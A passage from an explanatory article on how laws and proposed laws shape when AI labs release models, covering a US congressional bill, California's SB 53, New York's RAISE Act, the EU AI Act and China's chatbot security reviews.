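Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. After the Axios article, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. But to become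 law, a bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

State laws already affect when American labs can release models, but only slightly. California's SB 53 requires a developer to finish a public report on a model by the day it launches. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents quickly. Neither law sets a minimum testing period or requires state approval before a release.

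The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers or restrict a model's sale. A lab that isn't sure it complies may therefore release a model later in Europe than elsewhere. In July the EU postponed a separate set of duties, for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028.

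China has delayed releases more directly. Since August 2023, many chatbots there have had to pass a government security review before companies can offer them to the public. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August, after regulators approved it.
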